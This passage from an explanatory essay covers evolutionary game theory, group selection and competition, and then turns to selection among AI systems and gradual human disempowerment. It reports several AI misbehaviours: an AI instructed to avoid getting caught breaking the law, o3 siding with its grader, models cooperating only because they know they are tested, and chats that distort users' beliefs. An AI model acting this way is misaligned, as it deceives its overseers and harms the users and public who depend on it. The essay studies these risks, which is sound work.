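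The size of these effects depends on the assumptions. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the chance of a mistake can depend on the situation, the right error rates can make either equilibrium the stable one. For instance, if hunters experiment more when they are poor, a village stuck hunting hares might switch to stags much sooner. The hunters could also hold a meeting and agree to switch. Hunters who were confident that the others would keep the agreement would have no reason to break it.

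### Known endings and eliminated rivals

Retaliation can deter defection only if later rounds remain in which to retaliate. If both players know that the game will last exactly 100 rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last one. Since both will defect then, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99, or in round 98, and so on back to the beginning. Two perfectly rational players, each certain of the other's rationality, would therefore defect in every round.

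People don't usually behave like this. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play 100 rounds of a similar game, and both players cooperated in 60 of them. David Kreps and colleagues later showed that a small chance that the other player uses tit for tat can make it rational to cooperate until near the end. In their model, though, cooperation survives because the players are unsure about each other. Very capable AI systems that could predict each other's behaviour might lose this reason to cooperate, although they could find ways to make promises that humans can't.

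An uncertain ending harms cooperation much less than a known one. If rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a breakthrough that ends their relationship, δ can still be as high as 0.9. But if they expect the yearly chance to rise above 50 per cent and stay there, they know that cooperation will fail by then. That gives them a reason to defect the year before, and cooperation unravels backwards from there. A widely shared forecast that someone will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage could therefore end cooperation well before anyone has one.

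Being able to destroy the other player is a more serious problem. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator has a probability q of eliminating the cooperator. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gets 5 in every later round because no one is left to retaliate. If it fails, both players defect forever. Grim trigger now deters an attack only if δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − q)).

| Chance that an attack eliminates the other player | Lowest δ at which retaliation deters it |
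|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | Impossible |

At 50 per cent, even a perfectly patient player would attack, because patience also raises the value of the survivor's future rewards. In 149 BC, Carthage tried to avoid war with Rome by handing over its weapons. Rome then ordered the Carthaginians to abandon their city. They refused, and three years later Rome destroyed it, so there was no later round in which Carthage could retaliate.

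A survivor may also be worse off alone. If losing a trading partner left the winner with only 2 a round, a player with a δ of at least two-thirds would gain nothing by attacking, even if the attack were certain to succeed. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) is optimistic for related reasons. It argues that evolving AI systems would be under the same pressure to cooperate as living things, and that extra resources are worth less the more one has. A forager with a large catch loses little by sharing it, and may need the favour returned after a bad week.

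This argument is persuasive for agents that will need each other again. It is weaker for an AI that could replace its partners with copies of itself and store enough resources to survive any short-term setback. Even if it wanted few extra resources, it might want to remove a rival that could attack it later. The cruder results about elimination are therefore probably more relevant to a first mover than tournaments in which every player survives to the next round.

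### Experiments with language models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata, Lion Schulz and colleagues had language models play ten-round games against each other, simple programs and people. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4 behaved much like a grim-trigger player. If its opponent defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even when the opponent cooperated from then on. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Because one sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4's strategy, the experiment provides little evidence about how stable its behaviour would be elsewhere.

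In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed with tit for tat, grim trigger and other classic strategies. Successful players became more common in the next phase. Each tournament set the chance of a match ending after each round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent. Google's Gemini models adapted to their conditions, exploiting cooperative opponents and defecting more when matches were likely to be short. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly in hostile populations. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive. With a 75 per cent chance of ending, δ is at most 0.25, which is far too low for retaliation to support cooperation, so the OpenAI models' behaviour must have come from their training rather than the incentives in the game.

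The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, many of which discussed how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do. This suggests they were doing more than repeating a memorised strategy, though the explanations may not give the real reasons for the moves.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied how strategies evolve in groups of 12 agents who could give resources to one another, with each gift worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. The most successful half survived into the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. But separate groups of identical Claude agents ended up with quite different levels of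 cooperation. Small early differences seem to have had lasting effects, as expected in a game with many equilibria.

Cooperation still varies by developer in newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models have become more alike in competitive games but not in cooperative ones, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) finds that the leading Chinese laboratories' models also differ in how they cooperate. If cooperation depends this much on who trained a model, a population of AI agents could change its behaviour abruptly when a developer releases an update. Evolutionary models that assume small, gradual mutations do not cover such a change.

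*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models reproduce human behaviour, not what they would do for themselves. Open models from five families play 100 rounds with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, against either the same opponent throughout or a changing series of them. The prompt labels the moves "blue" and "yellow" so that the models are less likely to recognise the game. It also describes each model as a human with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. An AI that imitates a cautious person in this experiment might play very differently when pursuing a goal of its own.

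The models in all of these games play for points they can't use for anything. They also can't hide a project from the other player, make a binding promise, or use an early lead to change the rules. Like some of the models in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, they might recognise that they are being tested, and cooperate only because they expect the researchers to approve. A more informative experiment would give one player a growing chance of eliminating the other, and test whether it still cooperates once the other can't retaliate.

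## Selection between groups and cooperation on a large scale

Retaliation works best between a few parties who meet often and can see what the others do. It works much less well in a country of fifty million taxpayers, where someone who cheats keeps the whole gain and each of the others loses almost nothing. Free riders in such a group do better than cooperators, so if people copy whoever is successful, cooperation should gradually disappear. Yet some enormous groups cooperate, including the trillions of cells in a human body. One explanation is that groups with many cooperators outgrow groups with few.

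### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. The first has 80 cooperators and 20 free riders, and the second has 20 cooperators and 80 free riders. A member's fitness is the number of offspring (or imitators) it leaves. This equals 1 plus 3 times the share of cooperators in the group, but cooperators lose 0.5 by helping. In the first group, free riders have a fitness of 3.4 and cooperators 2.9. In the second, free riders have a fitness of 1.6 and cooperators 1.1.

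| | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Cooperators one generation later | 232 of 300 (77%) | 22 of 150 (15%) | 254 of 450 (56%) |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups but gain overall, because the first group triples in size while the second grows by only half.

In the early 1970s George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that separates these effects:

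Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is how much of a trait an individual has, z̄ is the population's average, and w is the individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. The first term is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness. The change in the trait's average is therefore the effect of selection plus the effect of imperfect transmission. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the second term is zero and only selection changes the average.

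Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, shows how to divide selection into two parts when the population consists of groups:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov(w, z) within each group)

W is a group's average fitness and Z is its average trait value, so the first part is selection between groups and the second is the average selection within them. In the example, selection between groups adds 10 percentage points to the cooperators' share and selection within groups removes 3.6, for a net gain of 6.4 points.

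This gain fades if both groups keep growing by the same rule and nobody moves between them. The cooperators' overall share peaks at 65 per cent in the third generation. The first group then contains about 91 per cent of the population, so its faster growth can't help cooperators much more, while free riders continue to spread within it. The cooperators' share is below 50 per cent by the eighth generation and keeps falling toward zero.

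For cooperation to last, the groups must remain different from each other. With these fitness values, cooperators gain whenever more than a sixth of the variation in who cooperates lies between groups. This share would be zero if every group had the same mix and 100 per cent if each group contained only one type. In the example, it starts at 36 per cent. Shuffling everyone at random into new groups of 100 would reduce it to about 1 per cent, and cooperation would start to decline at once. But if cooperators sought each other out in every generation and kept it at 36 per cent, they would increase until nearly everyone cooperated. Repeated competition can have a similar effect if successful groups split into new groups that differ from each other and replace those that fail.

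Price's equation can't predict whether this will happen, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues liken it to a footballer's explanation that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that this is useful information for a child who is learning the game, and values the equation as a general definition of selection. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price himself told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought.

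### Nowak's five rules

Martin Nowak worked out simple conditions under which cooperation can evolve through each of five mechanisms, one of which is competition between groups. In each, a cooperator loses an amount of fitness, c, to give someone else a benefit, b.

| Mechanism | Cooperation can spread if | If the benefit is three times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of giver and receiver | Siblings (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) don't |
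| Direct reciprocity | p > c/b, where p is the chance of meeting again | The chance must be above a third |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | The chance must be above a third |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours | People must have fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the largest group size and m the number of groups | Groups of up to 100 need more than 50 groups |

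Most of these conditions become harder to meet as a society grows. Strangers in a large city are not close relatives and may never meet again. Reputation can still support cooperation if people keep good records, as banks do when they share credit histories. Under the rule for group selection, cooperation needs more groups as the groups get bigger, though the rule is an approximation that assumes there are many groups.

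### Policing in colonies and bodies

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described several "major transitions" in evolution, in which things that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. A bacterium that began living inside another cell became part of the complex cell, complex cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

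Each new whole can fail if its parts compete. Honeybee workers, for example, can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. The queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son, 1/4 to the queen's son and 1/8 to a half-sister's son. She can therefore pass on more of her genes by laying eggs, but also by eating the eggs of other workers. Workers do eat each other's eggs, and nearly all the colony's males are the queen's. This policing doesn't require any individual to be unselfish. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, calls it a leading way of keeping a social group stable.

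A body has an easier start because it grows from a single cell. Its cells are genetically identical at first, so selection within the body has nothing to favour. But as they multiply, mutations make some of them different. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on the cooperation between cells. Cancerous cells multiply when they should stop, survive when they should die, abandon their normal work, take more than their share of resources and damage the tissue around them. Bodies have evolved checks against this, including mechanisms that make a cell kill itself if it starts dividing abnormally.

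These checks can improve as the group gets larger. Whales and elephants have far more cells than people, but Aktipis and colleagues note that they get less cancer than one would expect from that difference. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have one.

Policing may not be enough to create such a whole. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that it contributed little to the origin of bodies and insect colonies, because these began only where helpers were as closely related to the siblings they helped as to their own offspring. Bourke agrees about bodies but thinks insect families had conflicts from the beginning, such as over who would replace the queen. Large human societies don't have this close relatedness, so they depend much more on rules and enforcement. They also don't start again from a single cell, as each new body does, so a corrupt practice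 can spread through a society for centuries, whereas a cancer usually dies with its host. The resets that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose for AI staff would be closer to the way bodies start again.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included human societies in their list of major evolutionary transitions, but people can still reproduce without merging into a larger individual. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* repeats this criticism. Some scholars think this could change. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a debate about whether society might come to dominate people as an organism dominates its cells. Such a society could be extremely cooperative without being benevolent, just as the cells of a healthy human body cooperate even though the body kills tens of billions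 of them every day.

### Evidence from human societies

Human groups differ more in culture than in genes, partly because migrants and captives bring their genes with them but often adopt local customs. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) estimated that about 8 per cent of cultural variation lies between neighbouring nations, compared with about 0.5 per cent of genetic variation. By the reasoning in the two-group example, a custom that disadvantages individuals could spread through group competition if the group's gain were more than 12.5 times the individual's loss. For a gene, the gain would have to be more than 200 times the loss. Competition between groups is therefore a much more plausible explanation for cooperative customs than for cooperative genes.

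Selection between groups may be slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records from New Guinea to estimate how often local groups died out or dispersed, and found rates between about 2 and 31 per cent per generation. They calculated that a new custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. That is quick enough to help explain the rise of states but too slow to explain most changes in the last few centuries.

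Peter Turchin and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on a larger scale in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*. They simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 as a grid of squares 100 kilometres across. Each farming square began as an independent community, which could develop institutions that used up resources but helped large groups stay together. Communities with more of these institutions were more likely to win wars, and the losers sometimes adopted the winners' institutions. War became more intense as chariots and cavalry spread from the steppe. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the historical variation in where and when large states appeared, compared with only 16 per cent when the spread of military technology was left out.

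This is a good fit for such a simple model, but it supports the importance of war more directly than that of cooperation. Cavalry might have produced large empires just by helping rulers conquer and tax people. Turchin and others later built Seshat, a database of past societies, and *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) used it to compare 17 possible causes. Farming and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, had the strongest support. This agrees with the simulation but doesn't show whether people in the winning states were more cooperative or just easier to control.

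The database also has many gaps. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2019) used it to argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large. They retracted the paper in 2021 after critics showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence that nobody held the belief.

### The case against group selection

Many biologists distrust this approach because earlier versions of it were careless. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their breeding to save their population from starvation. George Williams and others replied that animals breeding without restraint would leave more offspring and eventually replace those that held back. They also thought individual advantage could explain most apparent restraint. For instance, a bird may lay four eggs instead of six because it can't feed six chicks.

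Another objection is that group selection adds nothing to kin selection. Gardner argues that the two are different ways of dividing up the same total effect of selection. Kin selection separates the effect of an individual's trait on its own fitness from the effect of its partners' traits, while group selection separates differences between groups from differences within them. In the two-group example, the 36 per cent of variation between groups takes the place of relatedness in Nowak's first rule, and cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 3 is more than 0.5. If this is right, the decades of argument about which process explains altruism were largely about how to describe the same process. But the equivalence also means that anyone who accepts kin selection has to accept that group selection is possible.

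The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to applying group selection to human history. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), he points out that a successful empire doesn't produce many small copies of itself, and that leaders often change institutions deliberately. He adds that soldiers may fight for pay or because their commanders will shoot deserters, so a conquering army need not consist of altruists. The last point is the most important for judging whether competition makes societies benevolent, because selection can favour a group whose members sacrifice a lot for it, whether willingly or under threat.

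A group's success also doesn't have to benefit its members. Farming supported larger populations than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over land. But Assadi notes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

### Kindness inside and cruelty outside

Selection depends on how well a group does compared with others. In the example, the first group triples in size while the second grows by half, so the first ends up twice as large as the second. It could end up four times as large by doubling its own growth factor, from 3 to 6, or by halving its rival's, from 1.5 to 0.75. Competition between groups can therefore favor groups that massacre or enslave their rivals as much as groups with fair courts and good harvests.

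In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated populations in which some people would make sacrifices to help their group and some were hostile to outsiders. Neither trait was likely to spread alone, but the two could spread together because people with both traits fought for their group and helped it win. Most of the time, the simulated populations were either frequently at war, with many people who had both traits, or at peace, with mostly tolerant and selfish people.

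Real wars seem to have a similar effect. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) reviewed research from countries including Sierra Leone, Uganda and Nepal, and found that people who had suffered more wartime violence later took part in more community organizations and behaved more cooperatively. The effect was clearest in how they treated members of their own group.

Groups can also compete in ways that reward kindness to outsiders. If people are free to move, a society gains members by being a good place for strangers to live. Rome gained soldiers by giving citizenship to many of the peoples it defeated. Outsiders may also unite against a group that mistreats them. Whether competition encourages cruelty therefore depends partly on whether groups can grow more easily by conquering people or by attracting them.

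### A world with one society

If humanity became a single society, it would have no neighbours to attack and could stop destructive competition, as a singleton might, but there would also be no selection between societies. Under Nowak's rule, for cooperation to evolve in groups of up to 100 members, its benefits must be about twice its costs if there are 100 groups, and about six times its costs if there are 20. When only one group remains, the between-group term in Price's equation is zero, leaving only selection within the group. Cooperation would then have to rely on other mechanisms, such as reputation, policing and repeated dealings.

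Cooperation might still survive, since companies, cities and religions could compete within a world society. Vallstrom expects cooperation to increase as people become safer and richer, and points to evidence that young Americans became more cooperative over 61 years. During that time war became a much smaller threat to most rich societies. But six decades is short compared with the centuries that Soltis and colleagues think group selection needs, so the trend is weak evidence of what would happen after a thousand years without it.

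Hanson thinks a merged world culture is already causing serious problems. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can correct its course quickly enough. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those that functioned badly. States have since absorbed them into a few hundred national cultures, whose elites increasingly share the same norms. Cultures now rarely die, while activists change them quickly and for reasons that have little to do with survival. In terms of Price's equation, selection has weakened while changes between generations have grown.

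Hanson calls the result "cultural drift". He thinks it affects norms that people can't easily change alone, such as when to marry and what deserves respect, but not technologies or business methods, because companies can still try different ones and competition removes the bad ones. His main example is falling birth rates, though he also suspects that drift contributes to problems such as mental illness and excessive regulation. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to almost stop. Insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would eventually replace the present culture. There are about 400,000 Amish, so if they keep doubling every 20 years, they will number eight billion in about 290 years. Hanson thinks their descendants would then create another rich world culture, which would also drift. On this view, unifying the world would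 make its values less stable.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if fitter cultures replace ours, selection is working as it should, so it is unclear for whom this is a problem. Hanson replied in the comments that people who value things in their own culture have reason to prevent its replacement, just as Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to resist a Christian one. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that the danger is to particular values rather than to humanity as a whole. Another commenter doubts that the Amish would stay the same as they grew, since liberal groups might split off from them.

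The forecast about innovation is weaker. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that Charles Jones, whose economic model Hanson relies on, says the model's results "are not a forecast". It also quotes Boyd, who thinks universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Even if the model is right about human researchers, AI is already speeding up research, as METR found at Anthropic. A shrinking population is therefore much less likely to stop innovation than it would be without AI.

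That would not stop culture from drifting, and Hanson's proposed solutions have their own problems. *The end of culture* suggests that more competent forms of government, such as futarchy, in which betting markets help choose policies, could work to make culture adaptive. But a government able to do this would have the kind of power over values that Hanson warns against elsewhere. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes instead that market competition will shape the cultures of AI systems, as long as people don't protect those systems from markets or force them to follow human culture. A commenter replies that the obvious adaptation for such systems would be to stop involving humans.

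Tan (2026) describes almost the opposite problem in *The sterile society*. Tan argues that modern competition selects too strongly for proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, and that this removes the variety a society needs to adapt. For example, a university that rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish might end up with many similar papers and few original ideas. Tan and Hanson could both be right about different parts of culture, since competition can be strong over publications and profits but weak over family life. But profit is also a proxy, so if Tan is right, leaving AI cultures to the market could make them very good at earning money while removing much of the variety that Hanson wants to restore.

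## Competition that produces outcomes nobody chose

Competition favors whatever spreads, and much of what people care about may not help them spread, so competition may not keep cultures healthy, as Hanson hopes it will. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how unguided competition might gradually eliminate everything people value while technology kept advancing. Bostrom claims that nobody has good grounds for being confident this won't happen, though he doesn't claim that it will.

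People are usually confident that progress will continue because evolution has led from bacteria to people, and history from famine to relative plenty. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view and thinks an observation selection effect undermines it. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of planets before intelligence evolves. People on the remaining planets would still look back on billions of years of unbroken success, just as they would if life nearly always flourished. So we can't tell from our own long record of success how often life flourishes.

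This argument discounts the evidence from before people existed, but not the evidence from recent history, because people would still be around to notice if living standards had stayed flat since 1700. Bostrom instead attributes modern prosperity to conditions that might be temporary.

### Copying and subsistence

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Hardly anyone does this, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to their children, not a desire for descendants as such. Birth control now lets people have sex without reproducing. Bostrom describes human nature as in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that it suits past conditions and selection hasn't yet adapted it to present ones.

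Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for two centuries, partly because people want few children and children take many years to grow up. Neither limit would apply to uploads, which are human minds copied into software. Suppose uploads earn 100 times what they need to survive, their number doubles every week, and the economy doubles every month. Their average income would fall to subsistence in about nine weeks. A government that guaranteed every upload an income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. Settling space wouldn't help for long, because an exponentially growing population would outgrow the resources within reach even if it spread at the speed of light.

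Population growth would slow once new copies couldn't pay for the computers they run on. By then, though, anyone who spent much time or money on unproductive things might not survive.

### Two bad futures

In the future Bostrom calls "the mindless outsourcers", uploads find it cheaper to rent abilities than to keep them. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can buy it from a specialist program. Later it might do the same with language, and then with decisions about its own life. More efficient competitors would displace uploads that kept all their own abilities. Eventually there might be an enormously rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it to benefit. Bostrom would consider this a loss because the machines could not feel anything, not because they were made of silicon.

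This depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that separate modules can work well together without being made for each other. If they can't, efficient minds might stay roughly human in design. The second is that consciousness is easy to remove. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that any sophisticated mind that models itself and the world is conscious to some degree.

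The other future, "all work and no fun", doesn't depend on either assumption. Workers stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive tasks that slightly improve some measure of output. Humour, love, art, sport and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone survive or reproduce.

Animals and people do many things with no obvious use. Biologists explain many of these as costly signals, which are reliable because they are hard to fake. For example, only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail. Future minds might likewise tell jokes and write music to show how capable they are, but Bostrom doubts it. Many displays exist to attract mates, which software that copies itself doesn't need. An auditor might also inspect a mind directly, much as a bank checks a borrower's accounts rather than the borrower's watch. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the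 potlatch ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on how values might survive among many competing AIs, Beren Millidge explains play differently. Anything that learns has to explore, and play and curiosity make it try unfamiliar things. This is a better reason for hope than signalling, because no auditor can certify a discovery that nobody has made yet. Still, a mind might explore efficiently without enjoying it, and there would be less to explore once civilisation had made all its major inventions.

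### Changing what competition rewards

People can lose this competition without dying out. Suppose people who value leisure and art own 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and people who only work own the rest. The first group's wealth grows at 2 per cent a year and the second's at 3 per cent. If this could continue, the first group's share would fall below 1 per cent in about 940 years, though the group would by then be over a hundred million times richer than at the start. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because most of the world's resources would go to something worthless. He accepts that pure workers might be good for everyone else if they created more resources than they took.

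One response is to stop such competitors from arising. Error correction during copying can prevent random mutations, but minds also change when they learn or when someone combines old modules in a new way. Some people alive now would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure. Bostrom thinks preventing all of this might require a completely static society, which would be bad in itself.

The alternative is to change which traits succeed. If a government took a third of the faster group's growth every year and spent it on concerts, both groups would grow at 2 per cent and their shares would stay the same. But a neighbouring country without the tax would still grow faster, so selection would operate between countries. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax long before its neighbour overtook it. Bostrom concludes that if competition is leading to a terrible outcome, only a singleton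 can redirect it, because a singleton has no outside competitors.

He also considers leaving the matter to individuals, who could spend their own money on what they value. But stronger competitors might rob them or capture the government, and their values might change over time. A future full of happy people is also a public good, so even if a million people wanted one, most might free-ride and spend their money on something else.

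### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Assadi thinks there are more ways out. He counts a future as evolutionary only if it results from competition that nobody set up on purpose, so companies competing in a market that voters deliberately created don't count.

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers were more numerous and usually won fights over land, so hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. After several thousand years, nearly everyone was a farmer. Jared Diamond called this the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one chose it. People couldn't have chosen otherwise without coordinating across whole continents, which Stone Age technology didn't allow.

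Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is avoidable only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give an advantage to whoever adopts them.
- Strong coordination between independent parties could do the same. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves.
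- A strong defensive advantage would let people ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Multiplying the probabilities that each condition fails gives a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi suggests no numbers, but if each condition has an even chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.

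| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

The second row is for someone who thinks that a world too distrustful to form a government would probably be bad at making agreements too. The third uses an estimate from a commenter on Carlsmith's talk, who thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack in space. To dismiss the possibility, someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold, either because they are nearly certain of a single one or because they are fairly confident of each, as in the last row. These figures also assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, 12.5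 per cent becomes 10.

The defensive advantage might also come too late. If it exists only between distant stars, competition on Earth could change people's values before anyone benefits from it. The Andamanese, by contrast, were protected from the beginning, though their protection weakened when ships improved.

### Whether competition decides everything else

The calculation is a lower bound only if competition always determines the future when all three conditions fail. Assadi himself gives reasons to doubt this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He thinks this probably makes them poorer, but they haven't disappeared. Religions and constitutions also keep features that seem to give them no advantage.

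Selection can also be very slow. If a custom reduces a country's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the country takes about 700 years to fall to half its size relative to a rival without the custom. Long before then, new technology may change which customs are useful. Chance matters too. If the future depended on who happened to win one battle, nobody would have chosen the outcome, but it wouldn't be the result of competitive advantage either. If competition has only a 60 per cent chance of being decisive when all three conditions fail, those cases contribute 7.5 per cent to the total instead of 12.5. The total could still be higher, because a world government might exist and fail to control competition, or collapse after a million years.

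Assadi thinks the present may be a poor guide to how much competition will matter later. Rich societies can keep inefficient customs, but income per person can't rise forever if resources are limited, and population growth might then return people to subsistence. Technology now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to displace the others. If invention slows down, the most competitive institutions will have enough time to do so. These are good reasons to expect competition to matter more in the distant future than it does now. They don't show that its effects will be unwelcome, because the most competitive institutions might be ones that people would have chosen anyway.

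### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made an early version of the argument that natural selection applies to AI. AI systems vary in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones, and some systems spread more widely than others, so they meet the conditions for natural selection. Selection would also work much faster on software, because many generations of AI might pass in a few minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

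Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, just as a male lion that kills another male's cubs has more descendants without trying to. Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its AI not to break the law, and a less scrupulous one that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

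How much a company gains by breaking the law depends on the fine and the chance of being caught. If an illegal deal brings in $1 million and there is a 10 per cent chance of a $5 million fine, the deal is worth $500,000 on average. If the fine is over $10 million, the honest company does better on average. A government can therefore change which companies selection favours among those it controls, provided it catches enough offenders. Hendrycks recognises that regulation and coordination could counteract selection, but adds that a system can spread by merely appearing useful, so customers' choices might not reward honesty. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, as when OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training.

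Millidge doubts that fierce competition leads to a world of identical, ruthless maximisers. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean and are still extremely diverse. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge also thinks competition produced human kindness, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and anger helps people punish cheats.

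Diversity doesn't guarantee value, as Millidge admits about plankton. The argument about kindness is more relevant, but it applies only to agents who have roughly equal power, gain from trade, remember each other and can't calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. Humans meet these conditions with one another, and AI systems might too, but humans might be much too weak for AI systems to treat them as partners. Very intelligent systems might also cooperate by constant calculation, without anything like a sense of honour. AI systems could therefore cooperate extensively with each other without protecting humans.

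### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if no AI system were selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Citizens influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by supplying the labour the systems need. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what companies produce.

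Governments would need people less as well. Oil states that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens have less reason to listen to them, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. AI police and soldiers would also remove the risk that security forces refuse an order.

Competition drives each step. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its economy or defence may fall behind its rivals. Competition can produce the final result even if nobody wants it and every AI system obeys its owner.

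The obvious remedies can also weaken people's position elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, nobody would starve, but the government would no longer depend on its citizens, who would still depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or land because AI systems outbid them. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment, and expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

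*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. This is a real example of competition rewarding the wrong thing, though ratings of individual chats are weak evidence about whether whole societies will lose control.

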